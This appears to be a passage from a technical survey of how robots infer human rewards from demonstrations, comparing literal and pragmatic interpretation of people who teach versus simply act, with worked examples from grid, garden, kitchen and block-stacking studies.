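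$$\tau^H \leftarrow \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals along the path, so $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$ is the reward the person earns during the demonstration. The term $\phi_\theta$ lists the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ, and η is how much the person cares about matching those totals compared with earning reward. At η = 0, the rule produces an ordinary expert demonstration.

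For example, suppose a demonstration lasts ten steps on a map with two good places and no travel time between them. Each step is worth 1 in the left place and 0.9 in the right. An expert stays on the left and earns 10. A noisy demonstrator with the same weights would average six steps on the left and four on the right, and copying that split earns 9.6. With η = 0.1, a mismatch penalty of 0.1 × (4² + 4²) = 3.2 lowers the expert path's score to 6.8. The split path has no penalty and still scores 9.6, so the person visits both places.

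The detour matters because the robot may later start somewhere else. The robot learns from the expert demonstration that the left side is good, but it learns little about the right. If it then starts on the far right, it may cross the whole map for an extra 0.1 reward per step and lose several steps of reward on the way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated grid. The robot started in the middle of the grid, and a simulated person steered it for the first half of the available time. The robot then acted alone from a random location, using what it had inferred. The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random and compared expert and instructive demonstrations on each, with rewards built from either 3 or 10 features.

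Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. Regret was significantly lower after instructive demonstrations. The inferred rewards and the paths they predicted were also closer to the true ones. On these last two measures, teaching helped more with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers take as a sign that a reward with fewer features is easier to teach.

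The experiments also varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, and regret was lowest in the middle of the range. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour is hard to teach because people with different rewards can act identically. In the paperclips game, a perfect expert makes two paperclips whether θ is 0.6 or 0.9, so the robot cannot infer the value from the action. A robot that expects some noise also expects people with different rewards to behave at least slightly differently on average, and a teacher can use those differences.

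Designers usually choose α, the robot's confidence in the person's choices, to reflect how often people make mistakes. This experiment suggests that α also affects how much a person can teach. A designer who sets it very high because the users are skilled may give them fewer ways to explain what they want.

The demonstrators in this experiment were programs that knew exactly how the robot learned. Whether people do anything similar is a question for psychology.

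### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments on this question in *Showing versus Doing*. They began with a model of what a teacher should do, which is to give examples that fit an idea and also rule out the alternatives. In their example, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both correct examples of even numbers, but a learner who saw only 2, 2, 2 would probably think "even" means "two".

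Their model applies this to demonstrations. It starts from an observer who performs ordinary IRL and ends up with a belief about θ after watching a path *j*. The teacher then prefers paths that leave this observer with a high belief in the true θ:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(\theta \mid j)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(\theta \mid j')^{\beta}}$$

The number β measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative path. At β = 0, the teacher picks a path at random.

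The model predicts that people will choose informative routes even when the destination already reveals the goal. Ho and colleagues prove this for a room three squares wide and two deep. The person starts in the middle of the near row, and the possible goals are the two far corners. To reach the left corner, they can go left and then forward, or forward and then left. Both routes are equally short, but someone heading for the right corner might also start by going forward and would have no reason to start by going left.

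As an invented example, suppose that a person going to the left corner starts left 45% of the time and forward 45% of the time, and steps into the corner 90% of the time once beside it. A person going to the right corner starts left 10% of the time and forward 45% of the time, and steps into the left corner by mistake 10% of the time when beside it. An observer who sees the whole path to the left corner should be 98% sure that it was the goal if the person started left, and 90% sure if they started forward. A teacher with β = 10 would start left about 69% of the time.

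In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The *doing* group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The *showing* group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them, and the partner did not know where the reward was. For two of the goals, one approach was more informative than another. The showing group used the more informative approach on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials for each goal, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

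The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing also swerved more on their way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving made the final move towards the goal look more deliberate. They noticed the pattern in the data before testing it, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had predicted.

The second experiment involved 58 people and a more complicated reward. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty per visit. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the goal earned 10 points. The demonstrators knew which colours were dangerous. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

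People who were doing the task took an efficient route to the goal. This leaves an observer unsure about many tiles, since a person might avoid an orange tile because it is dangerous or because it is out of the way. People who were showing how to do it walked over a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours.

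| Average per round | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of later steps on coloured tiles | 87% | 82% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

Entropy here measures how evenly someone spread their visits over the colours. The largest difference is in returns to squares already visited. An efficient person has no reason to go back to a square, so an expert demonstration would not include any returns.

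The two groups earned about the same number of points, because detours over safe tiles lost no points. This made teaching easier than in the paperclips game, where the person has to give something up. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when they have a reason to and lose nothing by it, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to teach.

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) models how a person who is showing weighs teaching against the ordinary reward. For each step, the person earns the ordinary reward plus κ times the increase in the observer's belief in the true reward, where κ measures how much the person wants to teach. Ho and his colleagues fitted the model to the data from the tile experiment. It explained the showing group's behaviour significantly better than a model without teaching for seven of the eight combinations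 of safe and dangerous colours, but did so for only one of the eight in the doing group.

The person in the 2018 model values making the robot's belief more accurate for its own sake, while the person in an assistance game values it only if it changes what the robot does. For example, if θ is 0.9 in the paperclips game, the robot will make 90 paperclips anyway, so the person gains nothing by telling it whether θ is 0.8 or 0.9.

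### Better data for the wrong model

Ho and colleagues then gave the human demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm. The algorithm assumed that every demonstrator was simply doing the task, which was false for half of them. It still recovered the true reward more accurately overall from the people who were showing the task than from those who were only doing it. Their detours had taken the showing group over tiles that the efficient demonstrators never touched.

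People learned more from these demonstrations too. For the 2018 paper, the researchers showed all 464 recordings from the tile experiment to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach them also helped, but by less.

Demonstrators' awareness of the robot can therefore violate the assumption behind IRL and still improve its data. When demonstrators know about the robot and want it to learn, the data may contain more information about the reward than recordings of the same people going about their day, so their awareness alone is not a reason for a reviewer to dismiss the data.

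The experiment may have made the algorithm look more robust than it is, because Ho and colleagues did not allow it to give a coloured tile a positive reward. An ordinary IRL algorithm would infer that someone who walks back and forth between two orange tiles enjoys orange tiles. With positive rewards ruled out, the algorithm could at most conclude that orange was harmless, which was correct. A kitchen robot would usually allow positive rewards, since people do like some things, so it could mistake a repeated demonstration for a strong preference. The robot could instead assume that people are teaching it, but that assumption has its own risks.

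### Teaching real robots

The demonstrators in these experiments moved a marker around a small grid, where it is fairly obvious what an observer needs to see. It is much less obvious with a real robot. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) found that people can complete a task perfectly and still produce demonstrations from which a robot learns almost nothing.

The first experiments were in simulation and used scripted demonstrations that always succeeded. When every demonstration used a similar path, grip and timing, a robot that learned from 30 of them grasped an object in 88% of attempts. Success fell to 10% when the path varied, and to 2.5% when the grip or the timing varied.

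They then asked 20 people with no robotics background to teach a real Franka robot arm. The participants wore a headset that showed a virtual copy of the arm, and moved objects by hand while keeping their fingers lined up with the virtual gripper. Half practised with visual guidance that showed a corridor for the path, the correct way to grip the object and a suitable speed, while the other half practised the same number of times without it. The researchers then switched the guidance off, collected 30 new demonstrations per task from each person, and trained a separate robot policy on each set.

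| Robot's success rate | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, which nobody had practised with guidance | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects into a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Lifting five kinds of fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

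Everyone in this study knew that a robot would learn from them, and every demonstration used for the tasks before the two-month break worked when the researchers replayed it on the real arm. Knowing this and succeeding at the task were not enough to teach the robot well, and neither was practice alone. A separate group of ten beginners received general warnings about speed, collisions and the robot's reach while recording. Their robots did little better than those of people who had practised without guidance, although the warnings differed from the training in content as well as timing.

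The robots here learned by imitation, not IRL, and this changes what counts as good teaching. People in the tile experiment helped an IRL algorithm by visiting a greater variety of tiles, whereas people who practised with guidance helped an imitation learner by becoming more consistent. On the prism task, the variation in their paths fell by about 85%. An imitation learner has to predict the next movement, and unexplained differences between demonstrations make that harder. Because IRL infers why someone is moving, 30 repetitions of one efficient route may provide little more information than a single demonstration.

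Demonstrators could be consistent and still show more than one way of doing the task. In the obstacle test, Sun and colleagues asked for 30 demonstrations passing on the left and 30 on the right, and the robots learned both routes. Even so, someone who has learned to teach an imitator well may teach a robot that uses IRL poorly. A company that switches between the two methods may find that its experienced operators, or their recordings, don't suit the new one.

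An earlier paper from the same group, *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), reached a similar result with a learner that combines demonstrations and reinforcement learning. After guided training with eight demonstrations, people's teaching improved the robot's performance by 89% on the skill they had practised and by 70% on skills they had not. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites further evidence that learning from demonstration depends heavily on the teacher's understanding of how the robot learns.

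The robot can also train the person by choosing which demonstrations to ask for. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, had a simulated robot arm request demonstrations starting close to the goal and then gradually further away. In a study with 26 people, this took less of their time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method of requesting demonstrations. People also taught better afterwards without the robot's guidance, including in new situations.

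If someone's teaching improves because of the robot's requests, the robot benefits, but this violates Bayesian IRL's assumption that the person's policy stays the same throughout. The designer cannot then treat demonstrations from the start and end of the session as samples of the same behaviour.

Many people would not choose to demonstrate at all. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at three stages of learning and asked how they would help. From the 204 answers, the researchers identified five kinds of help:

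- praising or criticising what the robot had done
- correcting a particular movement
- demonstrating the task
- giving the robot information, such as a map of the room
- deliberately leaving it alone.

These people could only say what they would do, and some might have acted differently with a robot in front of them. Still, their answers suggest that a robot that accepts only demonstrations ignores much of what a willing teacher could teach it. Leaving the robot alone is the hardest of the five for IRL to interpret, because someone who says nothing may be satisfied, testing the robot, or out of the room.

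The recent studies give strong evidence that people can learn to teach robots better, but weaker evidence about what people do without training. None of them used a real robot running IRL to compare people showing a task with people just doing it, so the best evidence for that comparison still comes from the 2016 grid experiments.

### Demonstrating what people would like to see

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may also demonstrate how they want it to behave, even if they do not usually behave that way themselves.

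*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five studies of the ultimatum game in which some participants believed that their answers would train an AI system to play. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Each study had about 200 to 300 participants, and the sums ranged from $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who thought they were training the AI were more likely to refuse unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that the training had ended.

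An IRL algorithm that treated these choices as if people didn't know the machine was learning from them would overestimate how much fairness matters to people in ordinary play. The choices are therefore biased data for predicting people, but they may be the better guide for a designer who wants to build a machine that acts as people want it to.

A person who usually gives vegetables a quick rinse may wash each one carefully while a household robot is watching. The robot might then wash every carrot for a minute, which could be what the person hoped for or could make dinner late. The robot cannot tell from the demonstration alone which is true, and asking the person is probably easier than inferring it.

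A designer cannot always avoid the problem by recording people who are unaware of the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people about AI training and obtain their consent. A company that records people in their homes may therefore find that much of the data it took to be from unaware people comes from people who know that a machine is learning from them. The notice may change how people behave, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

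## Deciding whether to read an action literally or as teaching

A designer who cannot tell whether people are teaching the robot still has to decide how it should interpret their actions. A *literal robot* interprets every action as an expert demonstration, with or without noise. A *pragmatic robot* takes into account that people may have chosen their actions to teach it. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener learns more than the literal meaning of a speaker's words by considering why the speaker chose them.

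*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement but does not know whether they may walk on the grass. It watches someone cross a garden. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good. A *literal person*, who only wants to get across, takes each route half the time. A *pedagogic person* always takes the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

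If someone walks on the grass, both robots conclude that it is allowed. If the person walks on the pavement, the robots reach different conclusions. Suppose each robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. The literal robot assumes a person would always use the pavement if the grass were forbidden and would use it half the time otherwise, so its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because it assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed.

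Either kind of robot can misjudge whether the person is teaching. A pragmatic robot watching a literal person may become certain that the grass is forbidden when the person just happened to take the pavement. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person stays unsure about something the person has already tried to make clear.

To compare these mistakes, suppose the robot must next carry a parcel across the garden. In this invented example, crossing the grass is worth 12 if it is allowed and −12 if it is not. Taking the pavement is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 2. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot asks, which is worth 12/3 − 2 = 2 on average. The pragmatic robot takes the pavement without asking.

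| Pairing | Payoff if grass is allowed | Payoff if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic person | 12 | −2 | 5 |
| Literal robot, literal person | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 6 | 0 | 3 |

### Why the literal robot is safer

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write $R_L$ and $R_P$ for the literal and pragmatic robots, $H_L$ and $H_P$ for the literal and pedagogic people, and $U$ for the shared payoff. Then

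$$U(R_P, H_P) \ge U(R_L, H_P) \ge U(R_L, H_L) \ge U(R_P, H_L)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so the literal robot cannot do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person has changed their behaviour to help the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with them as with the literal person.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with that person.

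The proof requires only that people's teaching leave the literal robot no worse off than before, even if they teach imperfectly. This condition can fail, as it did for the demonstrator in the paperclips game who taught too much and scored lower than an expert. The proof assumes more about the robots, since each must respond optimally to the kind of person it expects.

Given the ranking, the literal robot is the better choice for a designer who knows nothing about the person and wants to limit the damage. In the garden, the literal robot's worst average is 4.5, compared with 3 for the pragmatic robot. In general, the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, because the literal robot does worst with a literal person, and the pragmatic robot does no better with that person.

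Which robot does better on average depends on the share of people who teach, not just on the ranking. If that share is *q*, the literal robot in the garden averages 4.5 + 0.5*q* and the pragmatic robot averages 3 + 3*q*, so the pragmatic robot does better once more than 60% of people teach. A designer therefore needs to know this share and whether people teach in the way the robot expects.

### A test with real teachers

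Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from the tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some people showed a future player which colours were safe and others simply crossed the grid. They count all 60 people recruited, while the original analysis included 58. Each robot started with eight possible rewards, one for each combination of safe and dangerous colours, and treated them as equally likely. After every step, it updated its beliefs and guessed the most probable reward. The pragmatic robot assumed that people teach in the way described by the 2018 model of Ho and colleagues.

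As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the pragmatic robot did not gain its expected advantage over the literal robot. It did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did outperform the literal one when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was a mismatch between the model and the people.

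Some of the people who were supposed to teach may not have been teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% followed the teaching model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

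They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and just doing the task, with some probability of teaching at every step. A probability of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best overall, and the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who taught at that rate. But individuals tended towards either always teaching or never teaching, and accuracy again fell to 90% when the model used a separate probability for each person.

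This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. Milli and Dragan consider this the better reason to choose a literal robot, since a designer cannot correct for deviations nobody has noticed.

The participants were also teaching another person, not a robot. Reading these demonstrations as teaching did help the human observers in the 2018 study, which suggests that the problem lies more in the robot's model of how people teach than in pragmatic interpretation itself.

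### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it the model in which people switch between teaching and doing. This model predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

They use a small example to prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer the reward worse. In a kitchen version of the example, a robot has records of nine mornings and knows what the person wanted on each. The person wanted coffee on three mornings, and began by reaching for the grinder on two of them and filling the kettle on the other. On the six tea mornings, the person began by filling the kettle on two and opening the tea tin on four. Two models make the same predictions for coffee mornings but different ones for tea mornings.

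| Probability of the first action | Grinder | Kettle | Tea tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee morning, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tea morning, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Tea morning, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records exactly. Given the drinks, it assigns the nine actions together a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times the probability model B assigns them.

Now suppose the robot sees only the actions, considers coffee and tea equally likely beforehand, and must work out the drinks. The grinder and the tea tin give the answer away under both models, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Under model A, the kettle is equally likely for either drink, so the robot gives the true drinks on those mornings a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model B, the kettle suggests tea with probability 2/3. This is right on two mornings and wrong on one,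 which gives (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model B is worse at predicting and better at inferring. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 instead of 2 in the second calculation, which would reverse the conclusion.)

Model B outscores model A partly because the robot's prior is wrong. Tea was twice as common as coffee in the records, and model B's mistake about the kettle compensates for this. With the right prior, 1/3 for coffee and 2/3 for tea, model A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B 16/125 (0.128). A designer should therefore check the prior before blaming the model of the person. Correcting the prior would not have helped the pragmatic robot in the tile experiment, though, where the 58 people in the original analysis left eight recordings each and all eight rewards were equally common. When every available model is somewhat wrong, the one that predicts best can still be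 a poor guide to the reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked when a better model of the person does help. They first proved that, with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof imagines a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but, for certain rewards, is vastly more likely to take the precise actions in the robot's data. The researchers consider such a person unlikely in practice.

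They then proved a more hopeful result for policies that are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ increases, it does not become attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. If both the true policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃ have this property, then

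$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi}) \right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameter. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the true ones, and *c* measures how sharply those probabilities change with θ. If people with quite different rewards act almost alike, *c* is small and the guarantee is weak.

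To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The robot's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards a model trained on these players.

This does not contradict Milli and Dragan. A better model lowers the inequality's upper limit on the error, but the error may still rise in a particular case. The Lunar Lander players were also not trying to teach, so the result is a good reason to model people's ordinary mistakes more accurately, but weaker evidence for the pragmatic robot.

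### What pragmatic interpretation can gain

One argument for a pragmatic robot is that, in some tasks, a literal one cannot understand what the person is trying to tell it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) simulates a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do.

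On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its guess about which meal the person wants. A pragmatic robot infers that the person probably wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The meal therefore depends on how the robot interprets the wait.

To compute these interpretations, Fisac and colleagues looked for a pair of policies that fit each other. The person prefers actions that lead to a good result for the team, taking into account what the robot will learn from them. The robot updates its belief on the assumption that the person chooses this way. In this model, the person teaches only as far as it helps with the meal. With four possible recipes, the simulated teams cooked the right one this often:

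| How rational the person is (α) | Literal robot and person | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but every simulated person behaved exactly as their robot expected. The table therefore compares the best pairing in the ranking with one two places lower, and does not show what happens when the robot misjudges the person. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also found an advantage for pragmatic interpretation, again with artificial teachers and learners. It helped most when the learner saw only a few demonstrations and several goals could explain them.

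### A limit on what the literal robot can learn

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a more serious problem, in which a robot that reads the person's actions literally builds the wrong thing and the person cannot stop it. *Corrigible* here means the person can correct the robot through their actions.

In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and a person and then a robot each place one last block. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both of these blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns 1 and a misplaced one loses 1.

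A literal robot assumes that the person thinks only about placing a correct block. For the wide shape, that block must go at the side. For the tall shape, either position is correct, so the robot expects the person to choose each half the time. Let *b* be its belief in the wide shape beforehand. If the person puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

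This is the most the robot can learn from a block at the side, because the calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake, and assuming a noisier person would weaken the evidence. The garden has the same structure, with the pavement in place of the side and *b* = 0.5, which is why the literal robot's belief stopped at 2/3.

The robot will put its own block at the side only if it now considers the wide shape more likely than the tall one.

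| Belief in the wide shape beforehand | Belief after a block at the side | Robot's block | Finished shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | On top | Tall |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | On top | Tall |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | Either | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | At the side | Wide |

If the robot starts below 1/3 and the person wants the wide shape, no action by the person leads to that shape. If the person puts their block at the side, the robot puts its own on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side.

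The formula extends to other cases with two goals. If *k* actions are best for the person's goal, *m* are best for the other goal, and the observed action is best for both, the robot's belief in the right goal cannot exceed *mb*/(*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)). When the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing about which goal the person has.

The limit applies to a single action. In a longer task, each action with the same structure would double the robot's odds on the right goal, so a belief that starts at 0.2 would pass 0.5 after three such actions. But the person in the block game has only one block left. A household robot might be in a similar position if it starts a task it cannot easily undo.

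### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit by adding a round of reasoning to the robot. The robot first models a simpler robot that reads actions literally and usually, but not always, picks the better action. It then works out what a person would do if partnered with that simpler robot, and interprets the real person's action accordingly.

Suppose *b* = 0.2 and the imagined robot chooses by the noisily rational formula with α = 1. After a block at the side, it adds another at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it knows the shape is tall and mistakenly adds another on top only 12% of the time. The person can therefore expect these average scores:

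| Person wants | Score after a block at the side | Score after a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now does better to put their block on top, because the imagined robot is then less likely to spoil the shape. Only a person who wants the wide shape has a reason to put the block at the side. If the real robot assumes that people always choose the better position, it becomes certain that the person wants the wide shape once they put a block at the side, whatever it believed before.

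The preference exists only because the imagined robot makes mistakes. If it made none, someone who wanted the tall shape would score 2 with either choice, and a block at the side would again be ambiguous. The preference can also be small, so the robot's conclusion depends on how carefully it thinks people choose. With *b* = 0.2, its belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is about 0.95 if it assumes α = 10 for the person, 0.71 if it assumes α = 5, and 0.31 if it assumes α = 1. A pragmatic robot that expects a careless person (α = 1) would therefore still build the wrong shape.

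The researchers prove that one round gives the best possible result in what they call *action-separable* games, which must meet two conditions:

- Each goal has at least one best teaching action, and no action is best for two goals.
- Using that action costs the team nothing compared with a game in which the robot already knows the goal.

The block game meets both conditions. The paperclips game does not, because the person at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 on their own turn to teach the robot. The method includes a check that rejects games outside the class. In games that pass, the method takes about as much computation as planning for a robot that already knows the goal, whereas assistance games in general are much harder to solve.

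Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, found a related condition for teachers who favour informative examples without always picking the best one. If there are as many possible examples as ideas to teach, repeated reasoning between teacher and learner leads to perfect understanding exactly when there is only one way to match each idea with an example of its own. The garden meets this condition because "forbidden" can go only with the pavement, which leaves the grass for "allowed". But the robot learns slowly. After someone walks on the pavement, its belief that the grass is forbidden goes from 2/3 to 4/5 to 6/7 with successive rounds of reasoning, and reaches 99% only after 50 rounds. The one-round method is faster because it makes the strong assumption that people always choose the best signal.

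Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation in the block game, with two possible shapes and a range of starting beliefs and noise levels. Their test confirms the mathematics, but because no people took part, it does not show whether someone who wants the tall shape would put their block on top.

### How far the two results conflict

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the concern about pragmatic robots by arguing that, even if a robot's model of people is inaccurate, pragmatic interpretation makes it more responsive to what people do and gives them more control over the result. Milli and Dragan's theorem also applies to the block game, so both arguments can be checked on the same numbers. With *b* = 0.2, the average scores are as follows.

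| Pairing | Person wants wide (20%) | Person wants tall (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal robot, literal person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

This is the order the theorem requires. With literal people, the pragmatic robot finishes the wrong shape in 40% of games, because half the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side without meaning anything by it. The literal robot finishes the wrong shape in 20% of games, so the pragmatic robot's extra responsiveness does more harm than good here.

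The pragmatic robot's mistakes should become rarer as people learn how it interprets their actions, because those who want the tall shape can always get it by putting their block on top. People who want the wide shape cannot get it from the literal robot, however well they understand it, so its mistakes will not become rarer as people learn.

The two results are therefore compatible. Milli and Dragan compare how well the robots do given how people behave, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what people could achieve if they used the robot well. At *b* = 0.2, the pragmatic robot has the higher average if more than half of people teach. At *b* = 0.1, more than 78% must teach for it to have the higher average. When *b* is above 1/3, the two robots do the same thing in this game.

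The evidence supports a literal robot for people who will use it once or have never seen it before, such as visitors to a hospital. In the tile experiment, the only one of these tests with real teachers, the pragmatic robot had no advantage. Pragmatic interpretation is more attractive in a home, where the same few people can learn how the robot responds. It is also more attractive for rare but important requests, which a literal robot may be unable to recognise. Nobody has yet tested whether people learn these signals from a pragmatic robot.

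### Showing people how the robot interprets them

Designers can also have the robot teach people how it interprets their actions. This is useful because several codes for linking actions to meanings may work equally well. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or a blue button to show whether they want a red or a blue object. Pressing the button of the opposite colour works as well as pressing the matching one if both sides know the code. People tend to settle on the obvious code, which here is matching the colours, but a robot may have been designed with another one.

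*Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) studies this problem with a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. Someone who wants a notepad may point straight at it, but if a marker pen lies beside it, the robot cannot tell which object they want. Pointing to the far side of the notepad, away from the marker, would make the choice clear, but when the user is new, only the robot knows this.

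Their robot guesses the most likely object, θ\*, and moves the arm in the way that would have made the person's intention clearest:

$$a_R = \arg\max_{a} \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta^*)}{\sum_{\theta} \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\theta^*}(s) - Q_{\theta^*}(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the behaviour the robot expects from the person. The fraction is large when someone would make the movement for this object but not for the others. The condition keeps the movement useful by allowing it to lose at most ε in value compared with the best way of reaching the object. At ε = 0 the robot only helps, and as ε grows it puts more effort into showing which object the movement is for.

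In a study with 27 people, one group used this robot, one had to work out the code by trial and error, and one received written descriptions of it. Jonnavittula and Losey counted an attempt as successful if the person got the right object with fewer joystick inputs than average. The robot group did significantly better than the trial-and-error group in all three arrangements of the objects, and better than the written-description group in two of them.

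The demonstrating robot also had a clear advantage with a deliberately strange code, in which small left-and-right movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "reach for the soup can". Eight of the nine people who worked with this robot understood the code after one or two interactions. The ninth kept pushing the joystick the other way to cancel the robot's movements. The researchers suggest adding written instructions so that people like this understand why the arm is moving.

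What people learned did not carry over well to a new arrangement. The robot's confidence in the right object rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. But the robot was not helping in that part of the study, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

A robot can use pictures and spoken confirmations, as well as movement, to show people how it interprets them. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* cites evidence that these also help align people's teaching with what the robot learns. Hilpert and colleagues point to work suggesting that mismatches between teaching and learning are systematic. If so, a robot may be able to correct a common misunderstanding with a standard explanation, which would not work if people's mistakes were random.

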